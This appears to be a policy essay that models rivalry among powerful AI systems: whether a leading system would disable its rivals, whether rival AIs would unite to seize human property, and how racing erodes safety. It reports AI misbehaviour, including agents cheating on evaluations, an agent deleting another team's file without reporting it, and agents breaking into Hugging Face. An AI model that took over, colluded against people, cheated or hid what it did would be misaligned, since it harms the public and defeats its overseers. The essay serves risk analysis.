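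The systems considered here seek power to pursue their own goals. Whatever those goals are, other systems of similar strength could get in the way, so the leader has a motive to disable them while it is still ahead. Any system that follows can foresee this and has a motive to prepare a defence.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the first period of each system's existence takeoff. It lasts T days for every system and ends when the system is acting on its own goals and could plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The lag time, L, is how much later the follower's takeoff begins than the leader's. The attack time, A, is how long the leader needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The defence time, D, is how long the follower needs after its own takeoff to protect itself.

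If the leader's takeoff begins on day 0, its attack comes on day T + A. The follower's defence is ready on day L + T + D. Only the leader survives if its attack comes first:

T + A < L + T + D, or equivalently A < L + D.

Takeoff time doesn't affect which system wins, because both go through it. The leader has the advantage. If its attack takes less time than the follower's lag behind it, even an instant defence comes too late. Even with no lag, the follower loses if attacking is quicker than defending.

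Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each a normal distribution and calculate the chance that L + D − A is above zero. The table shows their two cases, with standard deviations after the ± signs. They don't name a unit, but days seem a natural choice.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag + defence − attack | Chance of one survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | Almost 100% |
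| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | About 0.3% |

The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations. With a 60-day lag, it is √(9 + 1 + 1), or 3.3, so zero lies 17 standard deviations below the average and the leader almost always wins. With a 15-day lag, it is √(9 + 9 + 1), or 4.4, and the leader wins only if the difference is at least about 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens roughly 0.3% of the time.

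Both results depend on knowing the times to within a few days. If the 30-day attack time had a standard deviation of 15 days instead of 3, the chance of one survivor would rise from 0.3% to about 22%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that actual attack and defence times favour the leader. One reason, from cybersecurity, is that a defender may fix the wrong flaws. Suppose a developer's computers have 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. There is a 99% chance that the defender finds a different flaw and leaves the attacker's open. Defence becomes easier than attack only when the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so a developer that starts doing this long before any attack could shorten its system's defence time.

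### When a failed attack is costly

In the basic model, the leader always attacks. If it instead weighs the risks, it attacks when

p × W + (1 − p) × F > N,

where p is its chance of success and W, F and N are the values it puts on winning, failing and not attacking. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it, leaving its rivals alone is worth 60, and a failed attack leaves it with 50. It will attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation would lower the value of failure to −100, it needs a chance above 80%. If failure costs it nothing, any chance is enough.

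Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading system to attack unless doing so carries a substantial penalty, such as a counterattack or the loss of trade with systems that make things the leader can't make as well. Letting the follower, the system that is behind, attack too makes little difference, because it would have to succeed despite its late start. It matters more if neither system knows which is ahead, because a system that might be the follower could be caught undefended while planning its own attack. That gives it more reason to defend itself first.

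The model rules out a bargain between the leader and its rivals, though both sides might prefer one to a destructive war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons, which they take from the political scientist James Fearon. Each side can lie about its strength, and the leader can accept a concession and attack anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep its word, which would make it more likely that several systems survive.

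### What additional rivals change

With more than one rival, the leader has to defeat all of them to end up alone. If it had a 90% chance against each, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 66% chance of defeating four rivals and a 39% chance of defeating nine. The real figures might be lower, because it would have to divide its resources between the attacks. The more rivals it had, the more survivors a failed attack would leave to punish it.

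These chances are independent only if the rivals have different weaknesses. If four developers rent computers from the same cloud company, one attack on that company might disable all four.

More developers also shorten the lag between the leader and its closest follower, because some of the added developers are likely to fall between the two. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't estimate by how much. As a rough illustration, if n developers each reach the critical level at a random time within the same two years, the lag averages 24/(n + 1) months.

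| Developers | Average lead over the closest follower |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months |
| 3 | 6 months |
| 5 | 4 months |
| 11 | 2 months |
| 23 | 1 month |

Going from two developers to five halves the lead to four months, but that is still a long time if an attack takes a week. The closest follower matters more than the rest, since it has had the most time to prepare. One developer a few weeks behind the leader may be a better safeguard than five that are two years behind.

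### Would AI-driven research widen the lead?

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, a lead matters only as a length of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the same lead gives a larger advantage when progress speeds up. Suppose a system takes nine months to get from human level to the point where its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader six months ahead becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, but its follower doesn't reach the earlier point until month 15. The basic model leaves this out because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the strength of the two systems doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds. They accept that a model in which relative strength mattered could give a different answer.

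*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI automates AI research, any gap between rivals can only grow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give some evidence that progress could accelerate enough for this to matter. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than broad human oversight, and by August it did 26%. They also cite estimates of whether a growing AI workforce would outpace the rising difficulty of research. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates after full automation, and the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9.

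If those estimates were right and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A follower that stayed four months behind would then lag by 40 months of progress at today's pace. But other constraints may well slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that larger models may need larger experiments, and that a training run can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a run that long, a four-month lead would amount to little more than one generation.

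#### How fast can followers copy?

The opposite view is that followers can use what the leader has built. In a forum post, Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could keep its best models for internal use, although a thief who took the weights could still undo its lead.

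Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this kind of copying. Each month, the follower gains a from its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the gap, G, by learning from the leader. If the leader advances at speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG a month, so it settles at

G = (v − a)/δ.

In Gan's example, δ is about 0.106, and the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace when the two are equally able. If we treat these speeds as constant, the gap settles at 0.87/0.106, or about eight months of the leader's progress. The table shows what would happen if AI made both developers' research ten times as fast.

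| | Gap, in months of progress at the original pace | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 8 | 8 months |
| Research ten times as fast, copying unchanged | 82 | 8 months |
| Research and copying both ten times as fast | 8 | 25 days |

So a great deal depends on whether AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up research. If it doesn't, the follower stays eight months behind but faces a far stronger leader, which could presumably attack faster. Secrecy would widen the gap by lowering δ, and halving δ doubles the gap. Gan's figures come from an invented scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not a forecast.

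Developers currently seem to catch up where they are weak. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that when a developer is 10 points further behind the best rival in a category, its next models improve by 4.8 points more. Some of this may be chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more typical one. The finding is also weak evidence about models that the leader never releases.

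*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) simulated three laboratories whose AI helps with research. When the laboratories shared little, their AIs' abilities gradually drifted apart. When they shared a lot, gains spread between them, but the first system went from human-level ability to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. Sharing may therefore keep rivals close in ability while leaving everyone less time to prepare defences. Burtsev chose the simulation's settings for illustration.

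#### A lead that grows through the economy

A leader might also outgrow its rivals without attacking them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies 4,000 times. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs involved self-reinforcing AI research. In about 20% of all runs, the economies were on course to converge.

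These shares are weak evidence about what will happen. Sytsma drew the strength of the research feedback uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, where a positive value means that a lead in technology contributes to its own growth. This choice of range alone made research self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs.

Even with self-reinforcing research, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop, far longer than the attacks in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples. But followers couldn't safely wait to respond, because once a leader with self-reinforcing research had five times the follower's income, even the strongest countermeasures Sytsma tested prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases.

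### Why several systems might survive

The best open models are only about four months behind the leaders in public comparisons, and the leading developers are probably closer to one another. By Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule, these short gaps are reassuring only if an attack would take longer than a few months. Breaking into a rival's network might take days, but disabling the rival permanently would require finding every copy of its model, including the backups, and stopping its staff from rebuilding. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages for defenders, including that they can watch their own networks and recover from damage, while attackers need time and risk escalation.

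Gradual progress would help defenders too. A developer with a slightly weaker AI can use it to find and fix flaws before its own takeoff ends, though the basic model treats a follower as helpless until then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that perhaps no single step in ability would be large enough to give the leader a decisive advantage, and that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Cyberattack ability, which matters most here, has spread quickly so far. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called Anthropic's Mythos the most dangerous model for cyberattacks, but reported that OpenAI was close and that Chinese and Japanese developers were catching up faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

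The threat of nuclear retaliation could deter an attack on an AI system that a nuclear power depends on. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed, partly because states can cut their command systems off from outside networks. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy explains that missile submarines are hard to find because they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly works through seawater. The threat of retaliation protects countries better than companies, though, because a nuclear power wouldn't fire missiles if one of its own developers sabotaged another.

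Developers in the same country would have to rely on its courts, police and regulators. A government that noticed an attack in time could cut power to the data centres behind it. Governments could also try to prevent a large lead. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

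But a pause gets harder to enforce as computing power grows. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that broke it after two years would need less than six. Chan and colleagues also warn that checks on power, including those between companies and between states, work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Human institutions can therefore protect the leader's rivals only if they act while the lead is still small.

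### Could three to five rivals last?

Three to five leading developers could probably coexist as long as progress is gradual and followers can copy most advances within months. A system attacking all its rivals would have to overcome different defences, probably in more than one country, before any of them could respond. That seems likely to take at least as long as any developer's current lead over the others, although nobody has good evidence on the timing.

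The greatest danger to this rivalry is a developer that automates its research and keeps the results secret. Its lead could grow without its rivals knowing how much defence they needed. Adding more rivals that are far behind would do little to help. The leader would find it harder to eliminate one rival with a nearly equal internal model than four rivals that are a year behind.

Nuclear deterrence might preserve only one system, or one group of systems, in each major power. That could leave two rivals, one American and one Chinese, whereas it took three sellers to lower tire prices in small American towns. If security rules also stopped customers from buying from the other side, each side's customers would face a monopolist.

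## Would rival AI systems unite to take what humans own?

If several powerful AI systems survive, they could compete fiercely over customers and chips and still agree to divide human property among themselves. People could not protect themselves from that by switching suppliers.

The argument for a joint seizure has five premises:

1. None of the systems cares, for its own sake, whether people keep what they own.
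2. Together, the systems could seize human property for less than it is worth.
3. They can agree on how to divide it, and each can count on keeping its share.
4. Robbing people doesn't make them much more likely to rob one another.
5. People can't offer them anything better, whether through trade or by paying them to hold back.

Most of the disagreement is about the last three.

### How rivals could reach a deal

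In 2019, Wei Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems will probably find it much easier to coordinate than people do. Two systems with different aims might even merge, by handing all their resources to a new system that pursues a weighted mix of both aims. Dai was arguing against Hanson's hope, in *Prefer Law to Values*, that robots will respect human property because they rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Merged systems would have no disputes to settle, so they would not need that law.

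Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. Ruthenis imagines a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations both want. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. But the two nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, usually without the tribe present, and the offer keeps coming up as a bargaining chip. Eventually both know about it, the intended victim makes a better offer, and the nations settle at the tribe's expense even though they still hate each other.

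AI systems may also have ways of building trust that people can't use. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that two AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. People couldn't safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AI systems may not coordinate easily. They may have no explicit goals that could be combined, and reading each other's code could be like two people trying to build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. Assadi adds that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will soon merge, but a one-off division of property is a simpler deal, and people have often divided spoils without being able to read each other's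 minds.

### What colonial history shows

One reply to Dai compares AI systems to the European colonial powers, which fought each other constantly but still divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who expected the laws that kept the peace among Europeans to protect their people too would have been disastrously wrong.

A commenter on Ruthenis's post disputes this history, saying that the colonisers mostly raced and fought each other while local peoples took sides. Choosing the right ally probably mattered, since the Cherokees did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, but the Cherokees eventually lost their land too. If the colonisers rarely cooperated, the comparison is even less reassuring, because it means rivals can dispossess people without agreeing on anything, each taking what it can before the others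 do.

Assadi uses the same history to argue that conquerors seldom take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and even the Mongols and the conquistadors left conquered peoples some of their property. Taking more could harm the conquerors. After the removal of the Cherokees, other tribes had less reason to trust American offers, which made the wars against those tribes worse.

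Assadi's most plausible case of a group gaining by seizing everything is the European takeover of Tasmania. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off for about 12,000 years, they had lost most of their technology, and they had no authorities the Europeans could negotiate with. Assadi concludes that people are in most danger if a separate, far stronger society of AIs appears suddenly, and in less danger if varied AIs develop gradually inside human organisations.

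Gradual development would probably help, but the milder conquests may also have been milder because the conquerors needed the people they conquered. The British in India relied on Indians to farm, pay taxes and staff the government. AI systems that could do all the work themselves would have less reason to leave people with anything.

### Would each system fear being next?

Hanson points out in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that the rest of society could already rob its retirees, but doesn't. Organising such a robbery takes a lot of work, and those who join in could become the next victims, as in the AI revolutions Hanson discusses elsewhere. If the intended victims are well connected, they will hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, and suggest other victims.

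Assadi makes the same argument about Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but doing so would undermine everyone's confidence in property. Assadi gave Russia as an example in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (Filan 2026), saying that its industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories.

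A small risk of later losing everything might be enough to deter AI systems from uniting to seize human property. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five equal systems could seize property worth $100 trillion at a total cost of $20 trillion. Each would gain $16 trillion. If each already owned $200 trillion, an extra chance of about 7% of later losing everything would cancel out that gain. The richer the systems become compared with people, the smaller the risk needed to deter them.

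But robbing people may not raise that risk. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not ours. Filan suggested to Assadi that the AIs could respect the property of everyone except those who do nothing useful. Assadi replied that weaker AIs would expect to become obsolete too, so they wouldn't want a rule that let others rob the useless. This argument works only if weaker AIs can't count on being upgraded, and Filan thinks AIs may be much easier to upgrade than people.

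In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace treats law as a promise by a large majority to defend whoever is attacked. To break it, plotters have to recruit allies until they hold most of the power, and anyone they approach might report them. This protection weakens if society divides along an obvious line, because everyone can then guess which side the others will take, and robbing the weaker side looks like a special case that needn't lead to more robberies.

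The line between humans and AIs is extremely obvious. Grace hopes that a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations would blur it. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* similarly recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both. Grace also points out that three agents who together hold most of the power could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. A world with three to five leading AI developers would be closer to the three-agent case, especially if all the copies of each model acted together.

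### Could trade pay better than seizure?

AI systems might leave people alone because trading with them is worth more than fighting them. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side would have a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that.

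Trade adds to the case for peace because its benefits continue year after year. Salib gives an example in an interview (Filan 2025, episode 44). The United States faces no serious military obstacle to seizing Guatemala's natural resources, but war is costly and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee.

Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, humans and AIs. Adding more AI systems doesn't change the comparison much if they share both the profits from trade and the proceeds of a seizure equally. Suppose n systems together earn T a year by trading with people, and the interest rate is r. Each system's share of all future trade is worth T/(rn). If human property is worth h and costs c to seize, each system's share of a seizure is worth (h − c)/n. Trade is therefore worth more if

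T/r > h − c,

and n has dropped out. In the example above, h − c is $80 trillion. At an interest rate of 5%, the systems would need to earn more than $4 trillion a year from trade with people to prefer it.

Competition may make T smaller, though. In the earlier example of an AI service, five sellers competing as in Cournot's model together earned just over half of a monopolist's profit. So if AI systems trade on their own account, the rivalry that gives people good prices also gives the systems less reason to keep people as customers. The systems might still gain from what they buy from people, such as labour.

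Salib and Goldstein accept that trade won't protect people from a system that could defeat them with almost no losses or risk. Whether trade protects people may also depend on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, which people need to live, it may do better to seize the power supply than to hire anyone. If it is short of advanced computer chips, which people can manage without, it may gain by hiring people for work that would otherwise use those chips.

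Salib also conceded to Filan that wages could fall too low for people to live on, even if hiring them were still profitable. If both sides could see that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they might fight now, because neither would want to wait for the other to attack.

People could also make seizure more harmful to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which would hurt AIs far more than people. This would raise c, and if c were greater than h, AIs would lose more than they gained from a seizure, however many systems took part.

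### What would it cost to buy off enough systems?

If trade isn't enough, people could try to break up an AI alliance against humans by offering some of its members a better deal. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that when each AI is a small player among many, it has an interest in upholding the rules that let it benefit from the others' work. According to *Give AIs a stake in the future*, AIs that kept dealing with people under human law could lease factories and buy power from them, and so outcompete any AI that didn't. But they would lose this advantage if an alliance were strong enough to take the factories.

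Suppose again that n equal systems could seize property worth h at a cost of c, so that each would gain (h − c)/n. If the seizure fails when k of them refuse to take part, people have to match the gains of k systems, which costs

k × (h − c)/n.

The cost depends on k/n, the fraction of systems that must refuse. The table again sets h at $100 trillion and c at $20 trillion.

| Systems | Gain for each | Cost if one-fifth must refuse | Cost if three-fifths must refuse |
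|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $16 trillion | $16 trillion | $48 trillion |
| 10 | $8 trillion | $16 trillion | $48 trillion |
| 100 | $0.8 trillion | $16 trillion | $48 trillion |

With 100 systems instead of five, each is 20 times cheaper to win over, but people have to win over 20 times as many.

The real cost could be much higher, because a system whose choice decides the outcome can demand more than an equal share. Suppose any three of the five systems could carry out the seizure, so three must refuse in order to prevent it. If people pay three systems $16 trillion each to refuse, the other two can offer one of them $40 trillion to rejoin the seizure and still make $20 trillion each.

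To rule out every such offer, people would have to ensure that any three systems together received at least $80 trillion. That means paying each of the five about $26.7 trillion, or $133 trillion in total, which is more than people own. If a seizure needed four of the five systems, the total would be $100 trillion, which is everything people own. If it needed all five, people would pay $80 trillion and keep $20 trillion. Keeping so little would hardly count as protection, and a system could still take the payments for a while and join a seizure later.

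The same kind of bidding would threaten the winners. After five systems had divided up human property, any three of them could take the shares of the other two. A system that expected this might not want to join, which strengthens Hanson's argument. But the systems could remove this worry by merging, or by building an enforcer that protected only AI property. The danger to people therefore depends more on whether AI systems can make a deal binding than on whether they can reach one.

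### When would more systems help?

Adding systems helps if one refusal is enough to stop a seizure and each system decides independently. A system might refuse because it shares people's aims, or it might report the plot in return for a reward. The table shows the chance of blocking a seizure if each system had a 10% chance of refusing.

| Systems | One refusal is enough | One-fifth must refuse | Three-fifths must refuse |
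|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

If protecting people requires a fixed fraction of the systems to refuse, adding systems can make people less safe. When each system has a 10% chance of refusing, close to 10% of a large group will refuse, which is too few if one-fifth are needed. A small group is more likely to reach one-fifth by luck. If each system instead had a 30% chance of refusing, the figures in the middle column would rise with the number of systems, from 83% to 89% and then 99%.

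Adding more AI systems won't protect humans if the systems are so similar that they would all make the same choice. It also won't help if those that refuse to take part do nothing to stop the others. Hundreds of AI agents apparently stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, but it still went ahead.

The number of AI systems that would have to refuse in order to stop a seizure depends partly on how much power people still have. As long as human police, soldiers and engineers can shut down data centres, a seizure might need nearly every leading system to take part in secret, and a single system could ruin it by warning people. If AI systems took over those jobs, a smaller group could succeed, and people might be unable to act on a warning. A fourth or fifth independent system is therefore likely to protect people most while they can still act on its warning.

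## Do more rivals also mean more danger?

An extra AI system might warn people about a plot, but it might also cause a disaster on its own. Suppose each system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does is 4% with two systems, 10% with five and 18% with ten. More systems also make it more likely that at least one is aligned, meaning that it shares people's aims. If each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41% with five systems and 65% with ten.

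Both calculations assume that the systems are independent. If five systems were so alike that they shared every flaw, the chance of a catastrophe would stay at 2% and the chance of an aligned system at 10%. So independence helps people bargain and compare advice, but it also makes it more likely that at least one system goes badly wrong.

### Can one good system stop a dangerous one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather have many superintelligences, with a tenth of them aligned, than gamble on a single one. They expect people to survive if a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned, but they don't say how large that is. Much depends on what the dangerous systems can do before the aligned ones stop them.

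We can combine the two sums to see how much this matters. Suppose 10% of systems are aligned, 2% are dangerous and 88% are neither. If a single aligned system can always prevent a catastrophe, a catastrophe happens only when at least one system is dangerous and none is aligned. With n systems, the chance of that is 0.9ⁿ − 0.88ⁿ. In the last column below, each aligned system instead has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

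| Systems | At least one is dangerous | At least one is aligned | Catastrophe, if one aligned system always prevents it | Catastrophe, if each aligned system has an even chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | 0.3% | 5.0% |

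Even with perfect protectors, the risk more than triples as the number of systems rises from one to five. It peaks at nine systems and doesn't fall below its one-system level until there are 31. The percentages are invented, and with a higher share of aligned systems the risk would peak at a smaller number. But a large number of systems can be safe even when a small number isn't, and the market seems likely to support only three to five leading developers.

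Whether an aligned system could prevent a catastrophe probably depends on the kind of harm. It could repair a hacked power grid, or warn people about a fraud in time to stop it. An engineered virus would be much harder to stop, because the defender has to protect everybody from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Systems that are neither aligned nor dangerous might also help if the catastrophe would hurt them.

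The risk from a larger group also accumulates over time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if AI systems kept fighting one another, people might be safer taking a one-time gamble on a single ruler. Suppose that gamble gives people a 10% chance of survival, while rivalry between several systems carries a 2% chance each year of a war that kills everyone. People's chance of still being alive would be higher under rivalry for the first 113 years and lower after that. Rivalry is therefore attractive mainly if the conflict dies down, or if people can use the time to make the systems safer.

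### How a race can make each system more dangerous

So far, each system's risk has been fixed at 2%, however many rivals it has. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who can get ahead by taking fewer precautions, so the risk from each system depends on the competition.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

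The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ.
3. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n.

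Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the expected loss, which gives s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The gain from a shortcut doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the expected loss falls as teams are added, because each team is less likely to win and build the AI that its shortcut makes dangerous.

Suppose enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so the range of ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Two teams take full precautions, but the chance of disaster is 33% with three teams, 60% with five, and 80% with ten. Halving the enmity between five teams cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

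Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know every team's ability. The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 1.

| Teams | μ = 2, each knows its own ability | μ = 2, all know everyone's | μ = 10, each knows its own ability | μ = 10, all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 53% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
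| 5 | 67% | 67% | 0.5% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 9.1% | 37.6% |

Adding teams raises the risk in almost every case, except when ability matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own ability. Then only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But this benefit doesn't last, because by the time there are ten teams, competition is stiff enough that fairly able teams cut corners too.

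Leading AI developers publish test scores, so they know a good deal about one another, although they can still hide unreleased models. Their situation is therefore closer to the cases where every team's ability is known, in which each added team makes a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, whereas a buyer hoping for lower prices would want them to stay separate.

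The model leaves out anything that might punish carelessness before a disaster, such as customers, courts or regulators. It also includes only the winner's AI. If the other teams release theirs too, more rivals mean more systems that could cause a catastrophe, and the race makes each one riskier. Suppose that going from two rivals to five raised each system's risk of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 4% to 18%, compared with 10% if each system's risk had stayed at 2%.

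Competition could instead make each system safer if customers paid for safety, but the improvement would have to be large. Five systems with a risk of about 0.8% each would be only as safe together as two systems with a 2% risk each.

### Do customers reward safer systems?

Sellers can compete on safety, as they do on price or speed, if buyers can see it. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lets buyers compare how often AI agents cheat. Cheating here means satisfying the scoring system, or appearing to finish the job, by a method the agent shouldn't have used. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios.

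| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, though smaller ones might be. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to developers.

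OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven best scores and the most business customers, as we would expect if customers rewarded safety. But those customers chose before the tracker appeared, and they may simply have wanted the most capable models. Buyers also have to choose between kinds of safety. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that two Gemini 4 models best resisted hidden malicious instructions, with attacks succeeding about 2% of the time, compared with 94% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

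*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers better evidence that developers could compete on safety. It reports cheating in all its tests of ability, but more capable models were no more prone to it. CyberScoop reports that the researchers attribute the cheating to training and alignment methods. If so, a developer can reduce cheating without giving up ability, and it has a reason to do so if customers notice.

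Rivals can also find each other's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Anthropic's reason for comparing notes, quoted in VentureBeat, is that no single team can think of every useful test. A monopolist would have no equally expert rival to check its work.

Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of other people. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It gave its user the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it reported nothing. A catastrophe would be an extreme case of the same problem, because nearly all of the harm would fall on people who never chose the system that caused it.

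A wide choice of models protects a buyer more than it protects the public. A careful firm can pick the model that cheats in 0.8% of runs over the one that cheats in 62.8%, but everyone else is still exposed to whatever the least careful firm picks. A new developer can't make the best available model worse, but it may release one that is worse than any already on the market.

### Why developers say they can't slow down alone

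Developers' statements in 2026 fit the racing model better than the hope that customers will reward caution. In July, the employees who asked the US government for ways to pace AI research wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if they cooperated.

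In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Developers may have reasons to exaggerate competitive pressure, since it excuses their own choices. They can also slow down alone to some extent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a long pause before any public disaster would be much harder to justify to investors.

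An agreement between developers to wait would remove the fear of falling behind, if they kept to it. They are less likely to do so when there are more rivals. As in Selten's model of cartels, each developer would be more tempted to stay outside the agreement and catch up or take the lead while the rest waited.

### When does a safety agreement become a cartel?

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

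Huamani (2026) argues in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law, which bans many agreements between competitors. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that leaving safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies "could kill us all".

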